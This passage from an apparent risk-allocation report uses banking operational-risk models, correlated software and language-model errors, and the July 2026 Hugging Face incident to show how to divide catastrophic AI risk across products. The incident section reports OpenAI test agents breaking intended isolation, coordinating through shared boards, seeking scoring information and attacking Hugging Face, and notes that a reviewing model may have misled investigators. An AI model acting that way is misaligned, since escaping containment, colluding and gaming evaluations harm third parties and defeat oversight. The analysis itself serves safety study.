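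These figures can't serve as shares of a total. Even at 5% each, 24 risks would add up to 120%. The categories also overlap, since AI that helped someone make a biological weapon could count under both dangerous capabilities and weapons. And the figures cover the whole world, so a developer would have to estimate how much of each risk came from its own products.

Saeri and colleagues describe the results as a summary of what experts believe rather than reliable frequencies. The experts may have concentrated on harms that are easy to count, such as financial losses, or imagined different routes to the same harm. Small changes to the definitions of harm could also move a risk above or below 10%.

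The 95% interval for dangerous capabilities runs from 16.9% to 26.4%, but it measures only the uncertainty in the panel's average answer. If most experts share a mistaken assumption, surveying more of them will narrow the interval without making the average more accurate.

### When the analysis is wrong

A developer may also use a flawed method to estimate a number. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) points out that a calculated probability of disaster is valid only if the argument behind it is sound. The theory may be false, the model may leave something out, or the calculation may contain a mistake. Model risk is the possibility of such errors and the harm they cause.

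Let X be the disaster and A the case in which the argument is sound. The probability of the disaster is then

P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A).

The second term can be far larger than the first. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano put the chance of a black-hole disaster at the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator, below 10⁻⁴⁰. Suppose there was a one-in-a-million chance that the argument behind that estimate was flawed, and a one-in-a-million chance of disaster if it was. The overall probability would be about 10⁻¹², and the 10⁻⁴⁰ estimate would contribute almost nothing to it.

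For the invented developer, suppose the shared flaw has a 0.1% chance of striking each year if the analysis is right and a 2% chance if it is wrong. If there is a 5% chance that the analysis is wrong, the overall probability is

0.95 × 0.1% + 0.05 × 2% = 0.195%.

The table shows the effect on expected shortfall in the worst 0.2% of years if nothing else changes.

| | Analysis assumed right | Allowing for error |
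|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance of the shared flaw | 0.1% | 0.195% |
| Total expected shortfall | $125bn | $196.25bn |
| Chat | $20bn (16%) | $39bn (20%) |
| API agents | $50bn (40%) | $97.5bn (50%) |
| Internal agents | $55bn (44%) | $59.75bn (30%) |

The shared flaw now accounts for almost all of the worst 0.2% of years, and the internal agents' own failure accounts for few of them. The API agents therefore become the largest contributor, although neither team has changed anything. Even a 0.6% chance that the analysis is wrong would reverse the order.

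Shares of expected yearly loss are much more stable in this example. The total rises from 0.35 to 0.54 billion dollars, but the API agents' share only rises from 46% to 47%. But a very large error in the flaw's probability would show up clearly in expected loss and only slightly in expected shortfall. If the true probability were 2%, expected loss would be 4.15 billion, almost eight times the corrected figure. Expected shortfall would be 200 billion, only 2% higher, because the flaw can't account for more than all of the worst years.

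The formula is difficult to use because it requires an estimate of how likely the disaster would be if the analysis is wrong. In this example, that case accounts for more than half of the overall probability, yet by definition the analysis can't provide the estimate. The developer might instead use the failure rate of similar systems or ask people who did not work on the analysis.

A critic could always suggest a higher number. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) discusses the related objection, called Pascal's mugging, that if tiny probabilities matter, a large enough imagined disaster could justify banning almost anything. The paper replies that people's estimates of the chance of an AI disaster are far from tiny, but that doesn't settle what number to use for one flaw in one company's model. The developer could at least ask critics to describe how its analysis might fail, then check for that fault.

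### What to do with doubtful numbers

The developer could report a range for each share. If the flaw's probability might be from 0.05% to 0.2%, chat's share of expected shortfall runs from 12.5% to 20%, the API agents' from 37.5% to 50%, and the internal agents' from 50% down to 30%. Managers would see that the ranking is uncertain, but the finance department still wouldn't know what to charge. If each team paid the top of its range, the charges would add up to 120% of the total. Each manager would also have a reason to argue for whichever end of the probability range made their own team's share smaller.

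Using several models side by side could reveal errors that the uncertainty range from a single model would not cover. It would also take more work, since SaferAI's method can take experts weeks or months for a single scenario. The models need to differ in more than who provides the estimates. SaferAI's human and simulated experts worked from the same benchmarks and the same figures for attacks without AI, so agreement between them would not have revealed a mistake in the benchmarks or the figures.

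To combine the models, the developer would again have to average their probabilities rather than their expected shortfalls. Averaging the shortfalls with weights of 95% and 5% would give about 129 billion instead of 196 billion.

A safety margin is simpler, but its effect depends on where the developer adds it. Raising the total by half would raise every team's charge by half and leave the shares unchanged, so it would not correct a mistake about which team contributes most. Doubling the flaw's probability from 0.1% to 0.2% would change the shares, but it would also double the API agents' charge from 50 to 100 billion. If the original estimate was right, the developer might restrict a useful product unnecessarily. Margins on several inputs also multiply. Doubling all four factors in the ransomware scenario would make the expected loss 16 times as large, or about $1.6 billion.

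Some safety rules don't depend on a probability. Touzet and colleagues examined five industries, including nuclear power and finance, and found that all of them combine risk estimates with fixed requirements. They think strong guarantees for AI will require new research, because developers can't yet explain how their models work in enough detail to prove them safe. A developer could still adopt simpler rules, such as testing a new model in one product before using it in the others, though this would slow releases.

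*Big Bang, Low Bar* points out that waiting for better numbers is also a choice, and the developer would carry the risk in the meantime. But not every decision needs a precise estimate. Under the original estimate, halving the chance of the shared flaw saved more than ruling out any one unit's own failure, and the corrected estimate almost doubles that saving. Work on the shared flaw would remain the better use of money as long as the flaw's yearly probability is above 0.06%, so the developer could begin before its managers agree on how much each team should pay.

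## When banks measured rare losses with their own models

Basel II, the international capital rules that the Basel Committee issued in 2004, let large banks use their own models to estimate the chance of accidents too rare to measure by counting past cases. The banks turned these estimates into an amount of capital, which they often divided among their businesses. An AI developer would have to do the same to divide its catastrophic risk among its products and deployments. In 2017 the committee decided to stop letting banks use their own models to set capital for such losses.

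The accidents fall under operational risk, which covers failures of processes, people and systems, damaging outside events, and lawsuits. Cirillo and Taleb (2016), in *Expected shortfall estimation for apparently infinite-mean models of operational risk*, mention the $6 billion that Société Générale lost through fraudulent trading and the $225 million that Bank of America lost through failures in integrating its systems. Such losses resemble AI accidents more than losses on shares or bonds do. A bank can check the price of the shares it holds every day and sell some to reduce its risk. It has no similar way to reduce the risk from a dishonest trader, and it usually discovers the fraud after the money has gone.

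### The Advanced Measurement Approach

Basel II offered banks three ways to calculate capital for operational risk. The simplest set capital at 15% of yearly gross income, and the next applied rates of 12% to 18% to the income of each business line. Under the third, the Advanced Measurement Approach, a bank used its own model, with its supervisor's approval. The capital had to cover one year's operational losses with 99.9% probability. Degen, Embrechts and Lambrigger (2007), in *The Quantitative Modeling of Operational Risk*, explain that regulators gave banks great freedom over the method because they hoped competition between modelling teams would improve it.

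A bank had to use four kinds of information: its own past losses, losses at other banks, scenarios of accidents that had not yet happened, and assessments of its business conditions and internal controls. Assessing controls matters because past losses don't reflect recent changes, such as a bank dismissing half its auditors last month.

In a common version, the bank sorted its losses into 56 combinations of eight business lines and seven types of event. For each combination, it estimated how many losses would occur in a year and how large each would be, then simulated many years. Rachev, Chernobai and Menn describe the capital as the simple sum of the value at risk of every combination. *Sequential Monte Carlo Samplers for capital allocation under copula-dependent risk models* notes that a bank could hold less if it convinced its supervisor that the different losses were unlikely to occur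 in the same year. The bank could then divide up the smaller total using Euler contributions.

Banks found it difficult even to sort their losses. According to discussion notes published by the European Banking Authority, they could assign losses to types of event better than to business lines. Fraud is easy to recognise, but a lawsuit over a bond could belong to the people who designed the bond or to the people who sold it. If AI developers have the same trouble, their records will support a division of risk by kind of harm better than one by product.

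### How heavy the tails were

In *The modelling of operational risk*, Moscadelli analysed more than 47,000 losses that 89 banks had reported to the Basel Committee in 2002. He pooled the banks' losses by business line and fitted a curve to the largest losses in each. The curve's shape parameter, ξ, determines how quickly losses become rarer as they get larger. For very large losses, the chance of exceeding x is roughly proportional to x^(−1/ξ), so a loss ten times as rare is about 10^ξ times as large. If ξ is 1 or more, the average loss is infinite, because losses grow at least as fast as they become rarer.

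The table gives Moscadelli's estimates as Cirillo and Taleb report them.

| Business line | ξ | Size of a loss that is ten times as rare |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial banking | 1.39 | 25 times as large |
| Payment and settlement | 1.23 | 17 times |
| Corporate finance, trading and sales, retail banking, agency services | Above 1 | More than 10 times |
| Retail brokerage | 0.98 | 9.5 times |
| Asset management | 0.85 | 7 times |

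Six of the eight lines therefore appeared to have an infinite average loss, though the evidence was weaker for some than for others. According to Cirillo and Taleb, the estimate was significantly above 1 for three lines (corporate finance, trading and sales, and payment and settlement). Commercial banking has the highest estimate but is not one of the three. *Infinite-mean models in risk management* (Chen and Wang, 2024) counts two lines significantly above 1. The estimate for asset management is based on 107 large losses.

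Regulators wanted banks to estimate their losses in the worst year in 1,000, which was far beyond the range of these data. A large international bank had about 200 losses a year above 10,000 euros, or about 200,000 in 1,000 years. When tails are this heavy, one enormous loss accounts for most of a very bad year, so estimating the worst year in 1,000 roughly means estimating the size of loss that only one in 200,000 exceeds. All 89 banks together had reported fewer than 50,000 losses.

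Chen and Wang list similar findings for harms closer to the ones people fear from AI. Studies of cyber losses and nuclear accidents imply a ξ between about 1.4 and 1.7, and pandemic deaths also fit curves with an infinite average.

### Two losses that are worse together

In 2006, Nešlehová, Embrechts and Chavez-Demoulin, in *Infinite-mean models and the LDA for operational risk*, warned about the consequences of such curves for banks' calculations, including the benefit banks expected from diversification. A small example shows the problem. Suppose a company has two units with independent losses X and Y, and for any x of at least 1,

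P(X > x) = P(Y > x) = 1/√x.

This corresponds to a ξ of 2, which is heavier than any of Moscadelli's estimates but makes the arithmetic easy. Each unit's value at risk at the 99% level is the x for which 1/√x = 0.01, or 10,000. For the two together, the exact formula is

P(X + Y > s) = 2√(s − 1)/s for s of at least 2,

and this equals 1% when s is 39,999. The company's value at risk is therefore about 40,000, twice the sum of its units' figures.

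The reason is that a very large total almost always comes from one very large loss, and a company with two units has two chances of suffering one. For the chance of a disaster in either unit to be 1%, each unit's chance can be only about 0.5%, and a unit has that chance of losing more than 1/0.005², or 40,000. The usual benefit of diversification disappears because an ordinary year in one unit cannot offset a disastrous year in the other.

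Chen and Wang report that for independent Pareto losses, the family of curves in this example, pooling raises value at risk at every confidence level once the average loss is infinite. In the example, adding up the value at risk of all 56 combinations would produce half the capital the bank needs, even though the method looks cautious because it gives no credit for diversification. Limits can fail in the same way. If the company capped each unit at 10,000 and assumed that this limited the total to 20,000, the chance of a loss above 20,000 would be 1.4% instead of 1%.

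The usual relation between the parts and the whole is also reversed. For the invented developer, the stand-alone risks added up to more than the total, and the incremental contributions added up to less. Here the total is 40,000, but the stand-alone risks add up to 20,000 and the incremental contributions, at 30,000 each, add up to 60,000. Because the units are identical, a fair division has to give each 20,000. Each would need only half that alone, so both would have a reason to leave. If they did, the capital requirement would halve, but the public would face the same losses.

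Expected shortfall doesn't help. One unit's value at risk is 10,000 at the 99% level, 1 million at 99.9% and 100 million at 99.99%. Expected shortfall averages these figures over every level above 99%:

ES₉₉(X) = 100 × ∫ 1/(1 − u)² du, with u running from 0.99 to 1.

The integral is infinite. So is each unit's average loss in the company's worst years, and infinity divided by infinity is not a share.

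A finance department might not notice that the expected loss is infinite, because a simulation of finitely many years always produces a finite average. The department would get a set of shares, but a second simulation would produce a different set, depending mainly on which unit happened to suffer the largest loss. Simulating more years wouldn't make the shares stable because, as Chen and Wang point out, the average of such losses keeps growing without limit as the sample grows.

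Moscadelli instead used median shortfall, the median of the losses beyond the value at risk. It is always finite, and for one unit in the example it is 40,000. But the median loss in the worst 1% of years is the value at risk at the 99.5% level, so median shortfall still doesn't reflect how bad the very worst years are.

### Putting a ceiling on the loss

Cirillo and Taleb object that no loss is really infinite. A bank can't lose more than it is worth, so they set an upper bound H and a lower bound L on its losses Y, and transform each loss into

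Z = L − H log[(H − Y)/(H − L)].

When Y is far below H, Z is almost equal to Y. As Y approaches H, Z goes to infinity. One can therefore fit a curve with an infinite average to Z, convert it back, and get a finite expected shortfall for Y. With this method, for a bank worth 100 billion, corporate finance's expected shortfall at the 99% level was about 20 times its value at risk, and ten times Moscadelli's median shortfall. Halving the bank's value lowered the expected shortfall by 13% and barely changed the value at risk.

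The ceiling is sensible for a bank's own losses. But Cirillo and Taleb explicitly exclude losses that spread from the bank to the rest of the system, and those are the losses that matter for an AI developer.

In the example with two units, expected shortfall depends heavily on the ceiling chosen for losses. Suppose the amounts are in thousands of dollars, so that each unit's value at risk is $10 million. If no loss can exceed H, one unit's expected shortfall at the 99% level is 200√H − 10,000. This is about $2 billion with a ceiling of $100 billion, which might be the company's value, and about $20 billion with a ceiling of $10 trillion, a rough figure for a global disaster. If the units had different ceilings, one at each of these amounts, the unit with the higher ceiling would bear about 91% of the pair's expected shortfall, even though both were equally likely to exceed any amount below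 $100 billion. Records of past losses could not justify that division, because neither unit would ever have had a loss large enough to show which ceiling applied to it.

Even when the average loss is finite, the data may give a poor estimate of it. Cirillo and Taleb drew 1,000 losses from a heavy-tailed distribution with a ceiling of 100 million and a true average of 5,940. The sample average was 3,516.

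### Good models that disagreed

Moscadelli's was not the only careful analysis. Degen and colleagues contrast it with work by Dutta and Perry, who used losses collected in 2004 and preferred a curve called the g-and-h distribution. It starts from a normally distributed variable Z and stretches it:

X = a + b × [(e^(gZ) − 1)/g] × e^(hZ²/2).

The parameter g sets how lopsided the curve is, and h, like ξ, sets how heavy its tail is. Dutta and Perry's estimates of h for whole banks ranged from 0.10 to 0.35. Two skilled analyses of bank losses thus led to different conclusions about whether the average loss was finite.

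The disagreement may partly reflect the data, because the 2002 losses came from banks around the world and covered a shorter period. But Degen and colleagues found that if losses follow a g-and-h distribution, the approximation behind Moscadelli's method becomes accurate so slowly that the method may give wrong answers at very high confidence levels. They also found that pooling can raise value at risk at those levels, even when h is in Dutta and Perry's range. So a bank that concluded its average loss was finite could still be wrong to count on diversification.

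While Basel II was still a proposal, Embrechts, Furrer and Kaufmann warned in *Quantifying Regulatory Capital for Operational Risk* that operational losses barely fitted the models' assumptions. De Fontnouvelle, Rosengren and Jordan found in *Implications of Alternative Operational Risk Modeling Techniques* that simple fits to the tail could produce implausible capital estimates, while other models gave more believable ones.

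Dutta and Perry made this a formal test by requiring a good model to produce a realistic amount of capital as well as fit the data. Some such test is needed to rule out models that would require a bank to hold more money than exists. But if two models fit the data about equally well, the choice may depend on what the bank considers realistic, and the bank would rather hold less capital.

### A simpler rule

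In March 2016, the Basel Committee proposed to withdraw the Advanced Measurement Approach. It said that the approach was complex and that banks modelled their losses too differently for their results to be compared. Moscadelli (2016) described the plan as a significant change of direction, under which banks would keep collecting data on their losses but stop using their own models to set their capital requirements. The committee adopted a revised version of the plan in December 2017.

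The new rule starts from the business indicator, a measure of the bank's income and activity. The basic charge is 12% of the first 1 billion euros, 15% of the next 29 billion and 18% of anything above that. For all but the smallest banks, a multiplier based on past losses then adjusts it:

multiplier = ln[e − 1 + (15 × average yearly loss / basic charge)^0.8],

where the average covers the past ten years. A bank with an indicator of 2 billion euros has a basic charge of 270 million. If it lost 18 million a year, the multiplier is 1 and it holds 270 million. If it lost twice as much, it holds about 335 million. If it lost nothing, it holds 146 million. National supervisors may also set the multiplier to 1 for every bank, in which case past losses make no difference.

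A bank can't lower this charge by choosing a more favorable loss distribution. But the formula no longer includes scenarios or controls, so a bank that fixes a dangerous weakness gets no credit until its losses fall, and a bank that starts a dangerous new business sees its charge rise only with the extra income. Under such a rule, an AI developer that had never had a catastrophe would get the largest discount, even if it had come very close to one.

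The rule also gives no guidance on dividing the charge. Two units that each have an indicator of 1 billion euros would need 120 million each on their own, but a bank that owns both has a basic charge of 270 million and has to decide how to divide the extra 30 million between them. Splitting the charge by income would be easy but, like Chatwell's token reserve, would assign almost nothing to an AI developer's internal agents.

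### How JPMorgan's investment office halved its risk

Operational risk was hard to measure because data were scarce, but JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office (CIO) got its risk measure wrong in 2012 despite having plenty of data. Two reports describe what happened: *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013), by the US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, and the bank's own *Report of JPMorgan Chase & Co. Management Task Force Regarding 2012 CIO Losses* (2013).

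The CIO invested deposits that the bank had not lent out. Its traders in London also held credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether companies repay their debts. In the first three months of 2012, the net size of these positions tripled from $51 billion to $157 billion.

JPMorgan limited the CIO's value at risk, measured over one day at the 95% level, to $95 million. In January the CIO exceeded its limit and pushed the whole bank over its own limit of $125 million. The bank's chief executive and chief risk officer approved a temporary increase in the bank's limit to $140 million. The staff who requested the increase said that a new model would soon cut the CIO's value at risk by 44%. The CIO began using the model at the end of January, and its value at risk fell from $132 million to $66 million. This put the CIO well within its limit, although it had not reduced its positions.

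The new model's developer, a mathematician who worked for the CIO, had never built a value-at-risk model before. The model ran on a series of spreadsheets, and staff copied data from one to the next by hand. One spreadsheet also miscalculated how much rates had changed. It divided the difference between the new and old rates by their sum, when the mathematician had meant to divide by their average. If a rate rose from 100 to 110, the spreadsheet returned 10/210, or 4.8%, instead of 10/105, or 9.5%. The task force thought this had probably halved the estimate of how much rates moved, and so lowered the value at risk.

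The Model Review Group, which was part of the bank's risk management rather than the CIO, was responsible for approving the CIO's model. The group did little testing against past results. It noticed some of the model's weaknesses but approved it on the understanding that the CIO would fix them later. The task force found some evidence that pressure from the CIO had hurried the review.

In May the bank went back to the old model and raised its published figure for the CIO's average first-quarter value at risk from $67 million to $129 million. By the end of the year the positions had lost at least $6.2 billion.

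The model did not cause the whole loss, and nobody would have expected a loss in the billions from a correct figure of $132 million. One-day value at risk describes losses on an ordinary bad day, but the traders' positions had grown too large to sell quickly. The bank had a more suitable measure, an estimate of the loss over a year at the 99.9% level, which stood at $6.3 billion early in 2012. A senior risk manager in the CIO dismissed that estimate as "garbage". Between January and April, the CIO exceeded its various risk limits and warning levels more than 330 times.

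### When a unit can influence its own measure

The CIO could influence almost everything that was supposed to restrain it. It built the model, pressed for quick approval, and had its own risk managers to explain away bad results. Its traders also reduced the reported losses by valuing their positions at the favourable end of the range of market prices. The bank later lowered its first-quarter income by $660 million before tax to correct those valuations.

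This can happen without anyone intending to cheat. The CIO believed that the old model overstated its risk, which was reasonable to investigate. But a team that is over its limit will look much harder for errors that make its risk estimate too high than for errors that make it too low. If it corrects only the first kind, the estimate will be biased even though each correction is honest. The researchers who run an AI developer's internal agents would be in a similar position if they also designed the tests of how dangerous those agents are.

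After the losses, JPMorgan replaced the CIO's leaders, strengthened its review of models and added limits on the size and concentration of positions. The Senate subcommittee recommended that regulators require banks to disclose any new model that substantially lowers measured risk, and that regulators then investigate the model. Such a rule is useful because it applies when a bank is most tempted to adopt a model for its lower risk estimates, and regulators don't have to prove that motive.

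A company could go further and adjust the limit whenever it changes the model. If a new model halves a unit's risk figure for the same positions, the company would halve the unit's limit until someone outside the unit has shown that the new figure is better. Under this rule, JPMorgan would have cut the CIO's limit from $95 million to $47.5 million, and the CIO's figure of $66 million would still have exceeded it. Limits that don't depend on a model are even harder to dispute. A bank can cap the size of a position, and an AI developer can cap how many agents run at once or restrict which systems they can reach.

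Allocation provides one check, because a unit that understates its risk may shift some of the total onto others. Suppose the team running the invented developer's internal agents cuts its estimate of the chance of the agents' own failure from 0.1% to 0.05%. At the 99.8% level, the internal agents' Euler contribution falls from 55 to 42.5 billion dollars. The API agents' contribution rises from 50 to 55 billion, because their own failure now accounts for part of the worst years. The API manager therefore has a good reason to ask how the other team arrived at its estimate.

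The check fails for risks that the units share. If someone halves the estimated chance of the flaw in the shared model, chat's contribution falls from 20 to 10 billion, the API agents' from 50 to 30 billion and the internal agents' from 55 to 40 billion. Every manager benefits, so none has a reason to object. The estimate for the shared flaw therefore needs a reviewer who doesn't answer to any of them.

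## The July 2026 Hugging Face incident and failures with a common cause

The shared flaw matters so much in the invented developer's figures because it makes all three products fail at once. In July 2026, hundreds of AI agents at OpenAI failed together when, during a test of their hacking skills, they attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the incident for METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents on the test and meant to isolate them from one another, but about 1,200 found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. About 700 took part in the attack.

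A developer that treated its agents as separate small risks would have considered it impossible for 700 of 1,200 to join an attack. If each agent had an independent 1% chance of joining, about 12 would join, and the chance of even 50 joining would be practically zero. But that total doesn't prove that the agents influenced one another, because about 700 would also have joined if each had an independent 58% chance. The timing is better evidence of influence, because participation among the agents in contact rose from about 20% to over 90% on 11 July, after one agent shared a discovery.

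### Three reasons for agents to fail together

**The same weights.** About 95% of the attackers ran on one internal research model. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also offers to the public. Copies of a model tend to have the same ideas. For example, agents set up two message boards about five hours apart, and the agent that started the second did not know about the first. Two agents also appear to have independently invented personal mailboxes. However, many agents had similar tasks, and a large share of the tasks were impossible because of mistakes in the test. Agents running on different models might have reacted in the same way.

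Comparing the two models gives a rough idea of how much the weights mattered. Of 1,196 transcripts from agents that used the main board, 1,074 came from the internal model and 122 from Sol. If Sol accounted for 5% of the 700 attackers, about 35 of its agents (29%) joined the attack, compared with 62% of the internal model's. The comparison is imperfect because the percentages are approximate and the two groups may have been active at different times.

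The agents shared infrastructure. They installed software from one repository, which did not keep their activity separate, so they could notice one another. OpenAI had also reduced the models' safeguards for the test, according to *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026). Shared infrastructure can also end a failure. Early on 12 July, many agents, including the main coordinators of the attack, stopped at the same moment. Wijk and colleagues think an outside process probably shut them down.

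**Influence.** Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, over 90% quickly joined in. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received assignments that originated with a single coordinator. Some agents gave up their own chance of passing the test to gather information for the others. But most also had reasons of their own. Wijk and colleagues used AI to classify the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. The AI classified 97 as wanting information about how the test was scored, 25 as following an assignment and 21 as wanting to help other agents.

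The evidence is strongest for infrastructure and influence, because the investigators could trace messages from the agents that wrote them to the agents that read them. The agents needed the shared repository to influence one another, so these two causes worked together. The evidence for the weights is mostly that the agents behaved similarly. OpenAI replaced the repository on 6 July, erasing messages from earlier agents, and new agents built new boards within two days. They therefore didn't need the old messages, but this doesn't show whether the model, the tasks or the repository mattered most.

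A developer could find out by giving the same tasks to different models in one environment, and to one model in several unconnected environments. Wijk and colleagues could not do this with the internal model, because OpenAI had deactivated it.

The incident also happened within one deployment, so it is weak evidence that a chat product and an API product would fail together. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* claims that the guardrails on the company's public products would have identified the behaviour as unsafe. If so, the same model would have been less dangerous in those products. A flaw like the invented developer's has to get past every product's safeguards.

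### Programs written separately

Backup software protects best if it fails independently of the software it backs up. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson (1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from the same specification without discussing the work with each other. Each program used simulated radar data to decide whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. After every program had passed 200 tests, Knight and Leveson ran all 27 on a million random inputs.

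Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed on less than 1% of inputs. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times the 126 expected if they failed independently. At least three failed together on 704 inputs, when less than one such case was expected. Knight and Leveson therefore rejected the assumption that the programs failed independently.

Many of the programmers had made similar mistakes. Four, for example, compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gave wrong answers in borderline cases because of rounding. Using programmers from two universities did not prevent this. A program from one university and a program from the other failed together 325 times, when about two joint failures would be expected if they failed independently.

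Backups still helped. Suppose a system takes a majority vote of three of the programs, chosen at random, and fails whenever two of them do. The published counts imply that it would fail on about 37 inputs in a million, compared with about 702 for a single program. Voting would therefore make failures 19 times rarer, while a designer who assumed the programs failed independently would have expected more than 600 times.

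Knight and Leveson tested short programs and warned that their result might not extend to other programs. Supporters of using several versions criticised the work, and the two researchers replied in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that some of the criticism was inaccurate. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) later concluded that minor differences in how programmers work would do little to prevent shared failures.

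Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) notes that language models have made programs so cheap to produce that people are experimenting with many versions of the same one. An AI developer could ask a model to write three versions of a safeguard, but the mistakes that model tends to make would be a further common cause of failure.

### Different models, the same mistakes

Language models also share mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) studied more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. On another set, the figures were 42% and 13%.

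After Kim and colleagues controlled for accuracy and other features, models from the same company agreed only about two to seven percentage points more often than models from different companies. More accurate models also agreed more often, even when different companies had built them. A developer that used a competitor's model as a backup would therefore get less protection than it might expect.

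Some of this agreement may be because certain wrong answers are especially plausible. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) corrected for this by using other models' mistakes to estimate how plausible each wrong answer was. Across 38 models and ten sets of questions, pairs of models still shared more errors than chance would explain. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is the maximum, the pairs with the most similar writing patterns averaged 0.17, and the least similar pairs averaged 0.09. Choosing models that write differently might therefore reduce shared errors, though the paper did not test whether this makes a combined system safer.

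A majority vote among models can also be less accurate than the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5% of the time. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of questions, but models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. If 15 models made independent errors, their majority vote would be right about 98% of the time even if each model were right only 75% of the time.

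The same problem affects models that check other models. Kim and colleagues found that a model used as a judge overrated less accurate models, especially those from its own company, because it accepted mistakes it would also have made. Wijk and colleagues relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts from the Hugging Face incident, although Sol had taken part in the incident. Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reviewing, and the investigators could not rule out that it had misled them.

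A developer cannot use any of these studies to estimate how likely its products are to cause a catastrophe together. The agreement rate covers only questions that both models got wrong, so two models could agree on every such question and still rarely be wrong at the same time.

Exam questions also differ from catastrophes in ways that could make these studies overstate or understate the risk of products failing together. A catastrophe usually takes many steps, and people or monitoring systems may interrupt it even if two models begin with the same mistake. But an attacker can search for a weakness that several products share, whereas the questions in these studies did not adapt to the models. The evidence is good enough to reject independence as a default assumption, but not to estimate how strongly catastrophic failures are correlated.

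Suppose the invented developer moved its internal agents to a second model, which also had a 0.1% yearly chance of a serious flaw. Expected loss would not change, because every product would face the same chance of a flaw as before. The average loss in the worst 0.1% of years would fall from 200 to 140 billion dollars if the two models' flaws never occurred in the same year. If half of each model's flaws also affected the other, the average would fall only to 170 billion dollars.

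### The beta-factor model

Nuclear engineers face a similar problem with backup pumps and generators. Their simplest way to account for it is the beta-factor model, which assumes that a fraction β of each unit's failures comes from causes that disable every unit in the group. The remaining failures are independent. If each of n units fails with probability Q, then

P(all n fail) ≈ βQ + [(1 − β)Q]ⁿ.

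Suppose a developer has three deployments and each fails in 1% of years. If their failures are independent, all three fail in the same year with a probability of 0.01³, or one in a million. If a tenth of each deployment's failures have a common cause that makes all three fail, that cause alone gives a probability of 0.1 × 0.01, or one in 1,000, and independent failures add less than one in a million.

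| Share of failures with a common cause (β) | Chance that all three fail in a year | Chance that at least one fails |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 in 1,000,000 | 3.0% |
| 1% | About 1 in 10,000 | 3.0% |
| 10% | About 1 in 1,000 | 2.8% |
| 50% | About 1 in 200 | 2.0% |

As β rises, the developer has fewer years with any failure, but a much higher chance of losing everything at once. A board that counted only the years with an incident would think the developer was becoming safer.

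If failures were independent, adding a fourth deployment as a backup would cut the chance that all four fail to one in 100 million. With β at 10%, that chance would stay at about one in 1,000.

The model is crude because it assumes that a common cause disables either every unit or none. Among Knight and Leveson's 27 programs, about 20% of individual failures coincided with another program's failure, but no more than eight programs ever failed on the same input. More detailed models use separate probabilities for two units failing together, three units and so on, but they require more data.

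A single β also doesn't suit products with different failure rates. The invented developer's shared flaw accounts for a fifth of the failures in chat, a quarter in the API agents and half in the internal agents. Giving the flaw its own probability, 0.1%, as the original table did, is simpler. The beta-factor model leaves out influence too, so it could not describe how the attack on Hugging Face spread from one agent to the next.

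### Why past data reveal little about joint disasters

Nuclear engineers can estimate β from records of similar equipment at many plants. An AI developer has few comparable records, and a long period without a joint failure is weak evidence that one is unlikely. In the example with three deployments, the chance of ten years without a triple failure is 99.999% if the failures are independent and 99% if β is 10%, so the developer would probably see none in either case. To be 95% confident that triple failures happen less than once in 1,000 years, it would need about 3,000 years without one.

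Butler and Finelli similarly argue, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, that experiments cannot show that separately written versions of a program fail independently at the extremely low failure rates needed when lives depend on the software.

Looking at correlation doesn't solve the problem. When β is 10%, the correlation between two deployments' yearly failures is only about 0.1, which most analysts would call weak. Yet all three deployments are a thousand times more likely to fail in the same year than if their failures were independent.

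A developer could study smaller incidents, which are more common, but the dependence between products' losses can be different in the worst years. Suppose two products' yearly losses follow a bivariate normal distribution, the standard two-variable version of the bell curve, with a correlation of 0.5. When one product has a year bad enough to occur once in 100 years, the other has a 13% chance of having one too. For years bad enough to occur once in 1,000, the chance is 5%, and it keeps falling towards zero as the years considered get rarer.

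Another model, based on Student's t-distribution with four degrees of freedom, can have the same correlation. In that model the figure levels off at about 25%, however extreme the years. Statisticians call this limit tail dependence:

λ = lim P(Y > VaR_α(Y) | X > VaR_α(X)) as α approaches 1.

Here X and Y are the two products' losses. The coefficient λ is 0 in the first model and about 0.25 in the second. Twenty years of loss data would not be enough to reliably distinguish the two models, and a developer that replaces its AI models every few months would not have even 20 comparable years.

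Near misses may be more useful than statistics because they can show how a joint failure would happen. According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May*, the behaviour behind the attack had emerged in OpenAI's research environment more than two months earlier. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI missed several warning signs. Those signs would not have been enough to estimate β reliably, but they could have shown which shared cause to fix.

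### Spreading a shared flaw or giving it its own account

A developer can divide the risk from a shared flaw among the products through which the flaw causes harm, as the examples so far have done. Or it can record that risk in a separate account and make it the responsibility of the team in charge of the model or safeguard. The table compares the two methods for the invented developer, in billions of dollars.

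| | Expected yearly loss: spread | Expected yearly loss: separate account | Expected shortfall, worst 0.2%: spread | Expected shortfall, worst 0.2%: separate account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
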